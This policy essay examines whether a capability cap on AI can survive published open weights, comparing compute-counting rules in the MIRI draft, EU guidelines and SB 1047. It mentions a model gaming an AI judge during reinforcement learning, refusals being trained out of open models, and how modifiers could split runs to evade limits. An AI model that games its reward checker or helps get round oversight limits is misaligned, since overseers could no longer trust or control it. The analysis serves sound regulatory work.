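# Open-weight AI models and the enforcement of a capability cap

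## What a capability cap is and how published weights threaten it

A capability cap is a rule that no AI system may exceed a stated level of ability. Researchers do not yet know how to make sure that a system much more capable than people would do what its makers intend, a problem known as alignment. A cap at roughly human level, for example, would give them time to work on this problem while people can still supervise AI. The cap has to hold everywhere, because a single system above it would bring back the danger it was meant to postpone.

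Much of the difficulty of enforcing a capability cap comes from open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine what it does. Some developers keep them private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish them, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. A cap that binds every company training large models could still fail if outsiders can raise a published model's capabilities from just below the cap to above it.

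Drafts of such a cap, including the international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mostly limit computing power, because nobody can reliably predict before training how capable a model will be. Developers begin with pretraining, a very large run in which the model learns to predict text and other data. They can forecast fairly well how good its predictions will get, but much less well which tasks it will be able to do. A regulator who relies on tests can therefore find out that a model breaks the cap only after it has been built. Computing power is easier to calculate in advance. The total is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the length of the run. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about $10^{15}$ operations a second and running at 40% of that, deliver roughly $3.5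 \times 10^{25}$ operations (FLOP) in 100 days. A compute threshold is a legal limit on that total.

Training compute is a loose proxy for capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126 and took an estimated $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, scores 148 but took an estimated $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, little more than a quarter as much. A compute threshold just low enough to block GPT-4 would therefore have allowed Kimi K2.5, a far more capable model.

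### What publication changes

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block requests, ban users, repair safeguards and, as a last resort, switch the model off. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes how the developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. People can keep and share copies, run the model on private machines where nobody sees how it is used, and change the weights as they like. If the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests, others can train the refusals away, often easily.

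Licences do little to control how published weights are used. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites Meta's open models, which Chinese military users allegedly adapted although the licence forbade it. It also notes that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for a different purpose.

Most of this literature is about misuse, and misuse is not quite the cap's problem. Someone who strips out a model's refusals makes it more willing, and leaves it about as able as it was. What threatens a cap is the post-release gain, the ability that others add after publication. There are four main ways to add it:

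- Post-training is any training after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a score for each try steers the changes to its weights.
- Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.
- Merging combines the weights of several models into one, with little or no further training.
- Scaffolding leaves the weights alone and puts software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or helper copies.

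A limit on training compute barely touches merging and scaffolding, since neither needs a training run of any size.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. Developers publish the weights of near-ceiling models, whose ability at release lies just below the cap.
2. Outsiders can raise the ability of such a model past the cap without breaking a compute limit.
3. Many people can try, and anyone can copy the result once one of them succeeds.
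4. Nobody can recall the published weights, or the improved ones.
5. Therefore a cap that binds only large developers fails.

Anyone who wants to keep the cap and reject the conclusion has to break one of the first four.

Premise 1 depends on what developers choose and what governments allow, so a rule could make it false. A release limit would do this by setting the highest ability at which anyone may publish weights some margin below the cap. People disagree about whether to restrict release at all. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, for example, proposes that American labs commit to regular open releases after independent risk evaluations. Developers might also stop publishing weights of their own accord. The leading American labs do not open even their older flagships, and Epoch AI's data show that Alibaba, which publishes many models' weights, kept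 its Qwen3-Max of September 2025 behind a paid interface. But these commercial choices give a cap's designer little assurance, because they can change with the next release.

Premise 2 is an empirical claim. It fails if the gains achievable on a small budget are smaller than the gap between the published model and the cap, or if the law counts later training together with the original run and someone can enforce that rule. The record of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, gives some reason to take the claim seriously. DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model on the base of its earlier V3. On Epoch AI's scale, V3 scores 133 and the May 2025 version of R1 scores 142, while estimated total training compute rose only from $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ to $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. DeepSeek had published V3's weights, so in principle an outsider could have done the same. But DeepSeek used its own data and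 staff, at a time when reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and easy gains remained. A regulator cannot infer from this one case how much a hobbyist could add to a model that has already had extensive post-training.

Download counts greatly overstate how many people could try to raise a model above the cap. *Moonshot AI releases world's largest open-weight model by parameter count* (Mo and Wu, 2026) cites a figure from China's industry ministry of more than 10 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open-weight models. But automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, and many of the files are small models. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most popular text models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, were about 400 times larger than others. Fewer people can work with a model near the cap. According to i-SCOOP, a technology site, Moonshot recommends running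 its largest model on 64 or more accelerator chips working together, and training it further takes more than running it. However, people can rent chips, and commercial hosts offer open models to any customer. Premise 3 would be false if the necessary hardware or skill were so rare that authorities could watch everybody who had it. It would be partly false if whoever succeeded kept the result to themselves, because there would then be one system above the cap instead of thousands.

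Premise 4 is the hardest to break because copies of a file remain after a repository deletes it. At about four bits per weight, a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes up roughly 1.5 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The best hope is to strictly control large clusters, since the weights can't be used without chips to run them. This could make the remaining copies unusable for most people, at least until chips improve or someone compresses the model.

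### The arithmetic of many attempts

Premise 3 draws its force from a bit of probability. Suppose 1,000 groups each try once to push a published model past the cap, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. (Nobody has measured the 0.1%; it is an illustration.) Each group fails with probability 0.999. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. In general, for $n$ attempts with chance $p$ each,

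$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

The overall chance depends mostly on the product $np$. With 1,000 attempts, holding the overall chance to 5% would require each group's chance to be about one in 20,000. To show that with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 60,000 failures in a row.

The groups' attempts are probably not independent, however, because they start from the same weights, read the same papers, use much the same data and face the same hardware limits. If the known methods can't raise the model above the cap, nearly every group will fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that these methods can work, in which case each group succeeds 1% of the time, and a 90% chance that they can't, in which case no group succeeds. Each group's overall chance is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one success drops from 63% to 10%, and stays at 10% even with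 10,000 groups. A serious test before release is valuable in this case, because if 100 attempts by the testers all fail, the chance that the methods can work falls from 10% to about 4%.

This correction has limits, because groups that share methods also learn from one another. When one group posts a partial success, the others can start from it, so $p$ does not stay at 0.1%. The fact that most groups are amateurs does not reduce the risk much either. If 990 groups have no chance and ten strong laboratories each have a 10% chance, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one success is 65%, whether or not a hardware requirement shuts out the 990.

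### How close open models are

The largest open-weight model of summer 2026 was Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched on July 16. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company put the full weights on Hugging Face on July 27. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, divided into 896 "experts", of which only 16 are active at a time. Moonshot AI acknowledges in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that the model trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis judged it comparable to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on April 23, so by that assessment anyone could download a model roughly as capable as a frontier model from three months earlier.

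The gap was larger on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack in one run out of ten. It never gained full control of the target when tested on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's engine for running web code, while the best models did so on about 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

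Several groups have expressed this kind of comparison as a lag, meaning how long ago the best closed models were as capable as the best open ones are now. These groups include Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's result. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) provide two newer measurements.

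| Source | Date | Open-weight model | Yardstick | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | The best on each day | General index (ECI) | 4 months on average |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test | April 2026 (test) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's overall measure | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
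| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Earlier frontier scores | 177 days |

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open model as level if it won in at least 5% of the resamples, which is a generous test. When Epoch AI required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI also suspects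 that its estimates understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs do not always release their best models.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 cyber tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, then looked up when a closed model with a similar success rate had come out. For the network attacks, it gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens on the same 32-step exercise that Kimi K3 later faced, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI puts less weight on these results because it has fewer of them. Its main caveat, the opposite of Epoch AI's, is that the open models are probably somewhat better than they looked, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

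The same DeepSeek model is five months behind on one test and eight on another, so the lag depends on the test. A trend is also hard to read because different groups produced their figures in different ways. AISI's estimate of the lag fell from 6 to 10 months in most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months, while Epoch AI's general measure rose slightly, from three months in its October 2025 analysis to four. Three to eight months is a fair summary of these estimates.

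A lag in months also doesn't measure how dangerous the follower is. GLM-5.3 is the model that Barry places six to seven months behind. In an October 2026 study included in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, it built working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet shipped.

### What a cap would do to the lag

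All these measurements come from a period when the leaders kept improving. Under a cap, the leaders stop at the ceiling. If the rule doesn't reach the followers, or they ignore it, they keep improving, and the lag becomes the time left until they catch up.

Epoch AI's scores allow a rough estimate of how long open models would take to reach the cap. In the first five months of 2026, they trailed by an average of 8 points. Leading open models gained a little over 9 points in the eleven months from DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version to Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and more than 3 points in the twelve weeks from Kimi K2.5 to K2.6. At those rates, they would close an 8-point gap in six to nine months. The scores have wide error bars and the pace may not last, but on any reasonable reading it would take months. After that, premise 1 holds by default, because the best open models are near-ceiling models.

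The lag also gives defenders time to prepare. AISI values it because defenders with access to the strongest closed systems can repair weaknesses before similar abilities circulate without safeguards. A cap would end this benefit, because once the leaders have stopped and the followers have caught up, defenders would have no stronger system to prepare with.

The gap could stay open if followers depend on the leaders more than their scores suggest. If much of their progress comes from distillation, they can copy the leaders up to the cap but would need their own methods to pass it. They also need chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes tighter American rules on renting computing power to Chinese firms, a reported delay to new models at Z.ai (the maker of the GLM series) and stronger defences against distillation at Anthropic, and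 suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. That is a news outlet's projection from other outlets' reports. Several Chinese labs deny that they rely on distillation, and Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence against a growing lag. Even if the projection is right, a nine-month lag would only lengthen the countdown. Export controls on China also do not affect open-weight developers elsewhere, such as Amazon, whose Ergo was about six months behind the frontier in December.

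## Deciding what the cap counts when models are modified

If one company trains a model and keeps the weights, a regulator only has to compare one total with one limit. Published weights make this harder, because the model that finally exceeds the cap may have passed through many hands. One company does the pretraining, another group adds reinforcement learning, and someone else merges the result with a third model. Whoever drafts the cap has to decide whose work to add together. There are roughly three options:

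- Run counting limits each training run by itself, whatever model it starts from.
- Lineage counting limits all the compute that anyone has ever spent on a model and its ancestors, meaning the models whose weights it inherited.
- Reachable-ability counting limits how capable a model could become if others put a stated amount of further effort into it.

In symbols, let $F_i$ be the FLOP in run $i$, $L$ the compute limit and $C$ the cap. Let $A(x(m))$ be the ability of model $m$ after a modification $x$, and $E$ the stated effort. The rules are then

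$$F_i \le L \text{ for every run } i, \qquad \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{lineage}(m)} F_i \le L, \qquad \max_{\text{cost}(x)\,\le\,E} A(x(m)) \le C.$$

Only the last formula, for reachable-ability counting, contains the cap itself, and it is the hardest to apply. Under run counting, a team needs to know only about the run it is planning. Under lineage counting, it also needs to know the model's history. Under reachable-ability counting, someone has to find the best modification, or nearly the best, that can be made with a budget of $E$.

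### Run counting in the MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the MIRI draft and its numbers, which they describe as best guesses. Articles II and IV contain the limits on training:

| Size of run | What happens |
|---|---|
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Governments ban any training run |
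| Above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Governments ban any post-training run |
| Above $10^{22}$ FLOP, up to those limits | The developer reports the run beforehand, and inspectors must approve it |
| Below $10^{22}$ FLOP | Anyone may train without oversight |

The draft defines "post-training" more broadly than usual, to include any training of a model that already existed when the agreement took effect. Otherwise, a developer could take an old model, continue its pretraining for another $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and claim to be within the $10^{24}$ limit.

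The lower limit exists because of models that developers have already released. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many were public. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, but think governments can stop people from making large modifications through post-training. This is plausible for large modifications, because a large training run ties up many chips for weeks, while someone can use a model privately on a modest machine.

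The weakness of the $10^{23}$ FLOP limit for enforcing a capability cap is that it restricts how much one run can change a model, regardless of how capable the model already was. A model just below the cap gets the same allowance as one far below it. Setting the limit low helps, but how low it needs to be depends on the best model already in circulation.

Another weakness is that neither article specifies when two runs count as one. DeepSeek's progress from V3 to the May 2025 version of R1 took roughly $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, based on the estimates of total compute given earlier. That would be seven times the limit if counted as a single run on an old model, but within the limit if split into eight runs of $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. A developer could stop just below the limit, save the weights and start again. An inspector could reasonably object that this is one run with a pause, since Article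 II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". That reading would be hard to justify for ten unrelated teams.

Some modifications aren't counted at all. Article II's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. It therefore excludes scaffolding, which the FLOP limits don't cover either. Merging is less clear. Averaging two sets of weights changes the parameters, but it probably isn't a training run because it is simple arithmetic and involves no search or learning. Using an automated search to find the best mixture probably does count as a training run.

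Scher and colleagues do leave some room for judgement. If monitoring of an approved run shows worrying abilities, the agreement's technical body can halt that run or a whole class of runs, but this power helps only with runs the body can see.

### Reachable ability in the Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a different approach in the American bill they announced in September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities matching or exceeding human ones across a broad range of tasks. A narrower alternative definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It does not mention systems that could easily be modified to do so.

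Under that wording, a company that builds a near-ceiling model could break the ban before anyone modifies the model. As long as the modification was easy, it wouldn't matter how many outside teams later worked on it, or whether they used training, merging or a scaffold. This wording therefore suits a capability cap much better than a FLOP limit does.

The word "easily" is a problem because its meaning depends on who modifies the model and when. A modification that takes $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP needs about 62,500 H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that costs $125,000, which a company can easily afford but most students cannot. If someone publishes a cheaper training method in 2028, a model that was hard to modify past the cap in 2026 becomes easy to modify past it, although its developer has done nothing new. A standard that shifts in this way is an awkward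 basis for criminal liability, and the sponsors propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what they call the "corporate death penalty" for companies.

A statute could deal with this by replacing "easily" with a specific budget of FLOP, money, skilled people and months, using methods known on the release date. The summary contains no such budget and doesn't mention published weights. When the sponsors announced the bill on September 3, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, called it "forthcoming legislation", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out. The summary bans developing and deploying superintelligent systems, so much depends on whether the full text counts publishing weights as deployment. If it does, the sponsors have in effect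 written a release limit. If it doesn't, the developer is still liable for having built the model, but someone who only reposts the weights may not be.

### Who answers for a modified model

The European Union and California have dealt with the related problem of deciding when a modification is large enough to make the modifier legally responsible for the resulting model. Their drafters also had to choose what to count, though they were not designing a cap.

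The EU's AI Act requires a model's "provider" to document it and, if it is among the most capable models, to assess and reduce its risks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat someone who modifies a model as the new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold and that a new provider has to document only the modification. The guidelines are not legally binding, and a court could read the Act differently. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes another Commission FAQ, in which operational control over the modified system also matters.

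The European Commission used a fraction because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model. That is fair to developers when the consequence is paperwork, but a cap should allow less extra training on larger models, and a fraction allows more. Someone could add $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to Kimi K2.5 without becoming its provider, about 19 times what the MIRI draft would allow in one run. For a model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP, the allowance would be $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, more than the estimated total training compute of GPT-4.

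Applying the fraction also requires knowing the original model's training compute, which developers often don't publish. If a modifier can neither find nor estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed threshold, which is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for models in the Act's top risk class and a third of $10^{23}$ for others. Oddly, whether a modifier becomes the provider can then depend on whether it can find or estimate the original compute. Suppose a team spends $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP modifying a lower-class model that took $10^{24}$ to train. This is well short of a third of the original compute, so the team doesn't become the provider if it can find or estimate that figure. Otherwise the threshold falls to a third of $10^{23}$, which the team has passed, and it becomes the provider.

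Elsewhere in the same guidelines is the most detailed example of lineage counting. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the top risk class once its cumulative training compute passes $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the European Commission had to say what "cumulative" includes:

| Compute spent on | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Weights that the model inherited or that someone merged into it | Yes |
| Private synthetic training data, including samples thrown away | Yes |
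| Synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| The teacher model in distillation | No |
| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |

The European Commission's treatment of private synthetic data closes a gap in the MIRI definitions. A team could spend $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP running a model to produce millions of solutions, keep the best tenth, and then spend $10^{22}$ FLOP training on them. Under a narrow reading of "training run", only the last step counts, whereas the Commission would count both the generation and the training. But the Commission leaves out the teacher's compute in distillation, which opens another large gap because a student model can gain a great deal of ability from its teacher.

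The lineage total also does little to constrain outsiders who modify a model, because the duties fall on providers. If a modifier adds $10^{24}$ FLOP to a model trained with $9.5 \times 10^{24}$, the total passes $10^{25}$. The addition is only about 11% of the original compute, so the modifier does not count as a provider under the one-third test, and the original developer did not do the extra training. The Commission could still place the model in the top class based on its capabilities, but only if someone noticed the model first.

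The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, used a fixed compute threshold for modified models. The bill covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have taken on a developer's duties for the result. An earlier version set the fine-tuning threshold at a quarter of the original model's compute. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that this required the original developer to give modifiers enough information to work out the quarter. A fixed threshold doesn't require that disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

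SB 1047's treatment of smaller modifications is more useful to a cap's designer, because the bill left these the original developer's concern. It required the developer to write, before training, a procedure for testing whether modified copies posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. It defined modifications broadly, to include giving the model tools, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software. This is close to counting reachable ability, but it was aimed at harm instead of general ability and stated no budget for the modifications, so a developer would have had to guess how determined a modifier to plan for.

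### Ten teams and one published model

Suppose ten teams each use $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to modify the same published model, one like Kimi K2.5, which took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. With 100 H100s at 40% of peak speed, each team needs about 26 days. Each team stays under the MIRI limit for a single run, but together they use $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, nine times that limit.

The ten teams might work in sequence, each starting from the weights the previous team published, so that the last model has had all ten rounds of training. Or they might work in parallel from the original weights, producing ten sibling models with one round each. Someone could then merge the siblings. The discussion of merging covers whether their gains would add up.

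| Counting rule | In sequence | In parallel | In parallel, then merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run, limit $10^{23}$ (Scher and colleagues) | All ten within the limit | All ten within the limit | Merge probably not counted |
| Whole lineage, limit $10^{24}$ | First team already over | All ten already over | Over |
| Lineage since publication, limit $10^{23}$ | Second team goes over | All ten within the limit | Merged model over |
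| All work on the published model, limit $10^{23}$ | Second team goes over | Second team to start goes over | Over |
| One third of original compute (European Commission) | No team becomes a provider | No team becomes a provider | No provider by this test |
| Fine-tuning threshold in SB 1047 (California Legislature) | Original model too small to be covered | Same | Same |

Counting the training compute of a model's whole lineage against the $10^{24}$ FLOP cap doesn't work for models that already exist. The original model is almost six times over the limit, so a shop owner who fine-tunes it on a few hundred customer emails would break the rule. For these models, the count has to start at publication or on the day the rule takes effect.

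Lineage counting from publication works well for the sequence, because the first team leaves $10^{22}$ FLOP of the allowance and the second can use no more than that. The method also allows the ten siblings, which seems right because none of them has had more than one round of training. A model made by merging all ten would have $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP of later training behind it and would exceed the limit.

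Merged models also need a rule for counting shared ancestors. If a regulator counts the original once, the merged model's full lineage comes to $6.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If the regulator adds the ten siblings' totals, the original is counted ten times and the sum is $5.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The EU's $10^{25}$ threshold falls between the two, and the guidelines don't specify which figure to use. Counting the original once makes more sense because it was trained only once.

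The strictest version, a shared allowance for all work on one published model, would apply to the teams however they organised themselves. But whoever trained first would use up nearly all of the allowance, leaving almost none for a hospital that later wanted to run a harmless project. The MIRI draft partly addresses this with exemptions that let the technical body approve medical and other uses it considers safe.

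Reachable-ability counting is missing from the table because its result depends on $E$. Suppose the regulator sets $E$ at $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP because that is what a well-funded team can afford. The original model passes if one such team couldn't push it over the cap. But after that team publishes its improved model, the next team can start from there and spend another $9 \times 10^{22}$, and so on. A budget sized for one team therefore misses improvements that build up across teams, just as a limit on one run misses those that build up across runs. The regulator can either test again before each new publication, which outsiders may not allow, or set $E$ at the combined effort that everyone is likely to make, here $9 \times 10^{23}$ or more.

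A larger budget also covers what a team learns from other teams' failures, which no compute total includes. Nine of the ten teams might fail and publish what they learned, and the tenth might then succeed with a single run of $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The successful model's lineage since publication would include only that run. The European Commission's accounting treats the nine failures as experiments that taught researchers something, and does not count their compute.

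### Who could know the total

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would know about all ten runs, because each is nine times the size at which reporting begins. Every team would have to submit its training code, its data and a FLOP estimate before starting. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. The body would therefore have files on ten runs that start from the same model. Article IV neither requires nor prohibits adding up their FLOP. A short amendment would be enough to require this. Each report would name the weights that the run starts from, and the $10^{23}$ limit would apply to the running total for those weights and their descendants.

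Teams could avoid this ledger by staying below the reporting line. About 90 runs of just under $10^{22}$ FLOP add up to the same $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and teams would not have to report any of them. The draft requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s at 40% of peak speed would need about 18 days for each run, so 90 runs in sequence would take about four and a half years. Ninety groups working in parallel would finish in 18 days, but they would depend on merging to combine their gains. The better merging turns out to work, the lower the reporting line has to be.

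Without a reporting duty, probably nobody would know the total. The one-third test doesn't require the ten teams to notify the Commission. Cloud companies know how many chip-hours they have sold, but usually not which model a customer trained. People who upload a modified model to Hugging Face can name the original model, but they may leave it out, and they rarely give a FLOP figure. A team that keeps its weights private leaves no public record of which model it started from.

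Even honest reports would have a margin of error. The European Commission accepts compute estimates accurate to within 30%. With the same tolerance, a team that reports $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP may have used $1.17 \times 10^{23}$, which is over the MIRI limit.

A regulator could also try to measure how much each modification changed a model, rather than how much compute it used. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues looked at when a change in behaviour should make an altered model count as a new one. They found it difficult to set a threshold and called for experiments on how well measures such as fine-tuning compute track changes in behaviour. To enforce a cap this way, the regulator would also need access to the altered model, which a private modifier doesn't have to give.

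This is a strong reason to judge a model by its reachable ability before anyone publishes it, with $E$ set for the combined effort of many groups. The regulator can still examine the model then, without relying on later reports from people who may not send them. Run limits and a ledger of starting weights would still be useful for models that are already out. But a compute budget of $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP is of little use to a regulator who can't tell how much ability that compute adds.

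## Estimating what further training adds to a published model

At $2 an hour for an H100, the ten teams' $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP would cost about $1.25 million. The gain depends on how they train the model. They can train it to imitate good answers, reinforce correct answers to problems that a program can check, or train it on more text. Serious projects usually combine these methods.

### Imitation, practice and more reading

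Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is imitation. A team collects prompts with good answers, and the training adjusts the weights so that the model gives each next token of the good answer a higher probability. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns. Free software does this, so the hard part is finding good answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, point out that human-written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a model would benefit from seeing.

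Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs little compute. A common rule of thumb is 6 floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter per training token. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so training it twice on 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would take about $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. That costs roughly $2,500 in chip time and is well below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP.

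Reinforcement learning (RL) is practice. For each question, the model writes a group of answers (16 in DeepSeek's case) and a checker gives each one a reward, say 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if not. The training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. DeepSeek's method weights answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, by its "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

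If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, no answer is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question. RL therefore needs a large supply of questions that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

This kind of training also needs a checker that the model can't fool. Guo and colleagues compared maths answers with known solutions and ran programs against test cases. When they used another model to judge how helpful an answer was, the judge's scores kept rising while the trained model got worse at programming contests. They therefore used such judges only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step run. This suggests that outsiders can add most where checking is easy, as in maths and programming. The same is probably true of hacking, since it is usually obvious whether an attack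 worked. Skills such as writing or long-term strategy are harder to train this way.

RL is also harder to run than SFT because some chips generate answers while others update the weights, and the two groups must stay synchronized. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, found that small numerical mismatches between the two groups could crash a run several days in. But they published their fix, training software, practice problems and full recipe, so the next team needs less skill than they did.

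Continued pretraining resumes the original task of predicting text, usually in one field, and mainly adds knowledge. It needs far more data than SFT. Training Kimi K2.5, which has 32 billion active parameters, on a trillion more tokens would take $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, nearly twice the MIRI draft's limit for post-training.

Continued pretraining can also make later RL work better. In *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the Cursor Research Team (2026), from the company that makes the AI code editor Cursor, describes giving copies of a small model from Alibaba's Qwen series three different amounts of continued pretraining on code, followed by brief SFT and identical RL. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards in RL. Someone who estimates the gain from each method separately, starting from the published weights, would miss this effect.

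### Converting gains into compute

A ten-point gain on a maths test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a programming test or with a compute threshold. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. For a model trained with compute $C$, the gain is $C'/C$, where $C'$ is the estimated compute needed to reach the improved model's score through pretraining alone.

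One of their examples is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On several tests it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 20. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves and worked from published results in this way, which is why many of their figures are lower bounds. These are some of their estimates for methods that involve fine-tuning:

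| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost as share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned science and maths text | About 5 on science, over 67 on maths | About 10% |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% |
| Examples and human ratings (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tasks | About 0.3% |

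"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) reviews methods for improving a model after its initial training, including prompting and scaffolds. Most of these methods improved benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Davidson and colleagues warn that most of these gains are confined to one field, whereas extra pretraining helps with nearly everything. If the gains applied to every ability, they would badly undermine a compute threshold. A gain of 5 would make a model trained with $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP perform like one trained with $2.5 \times 10^{24}$, which is over the MIRI draft's limit.

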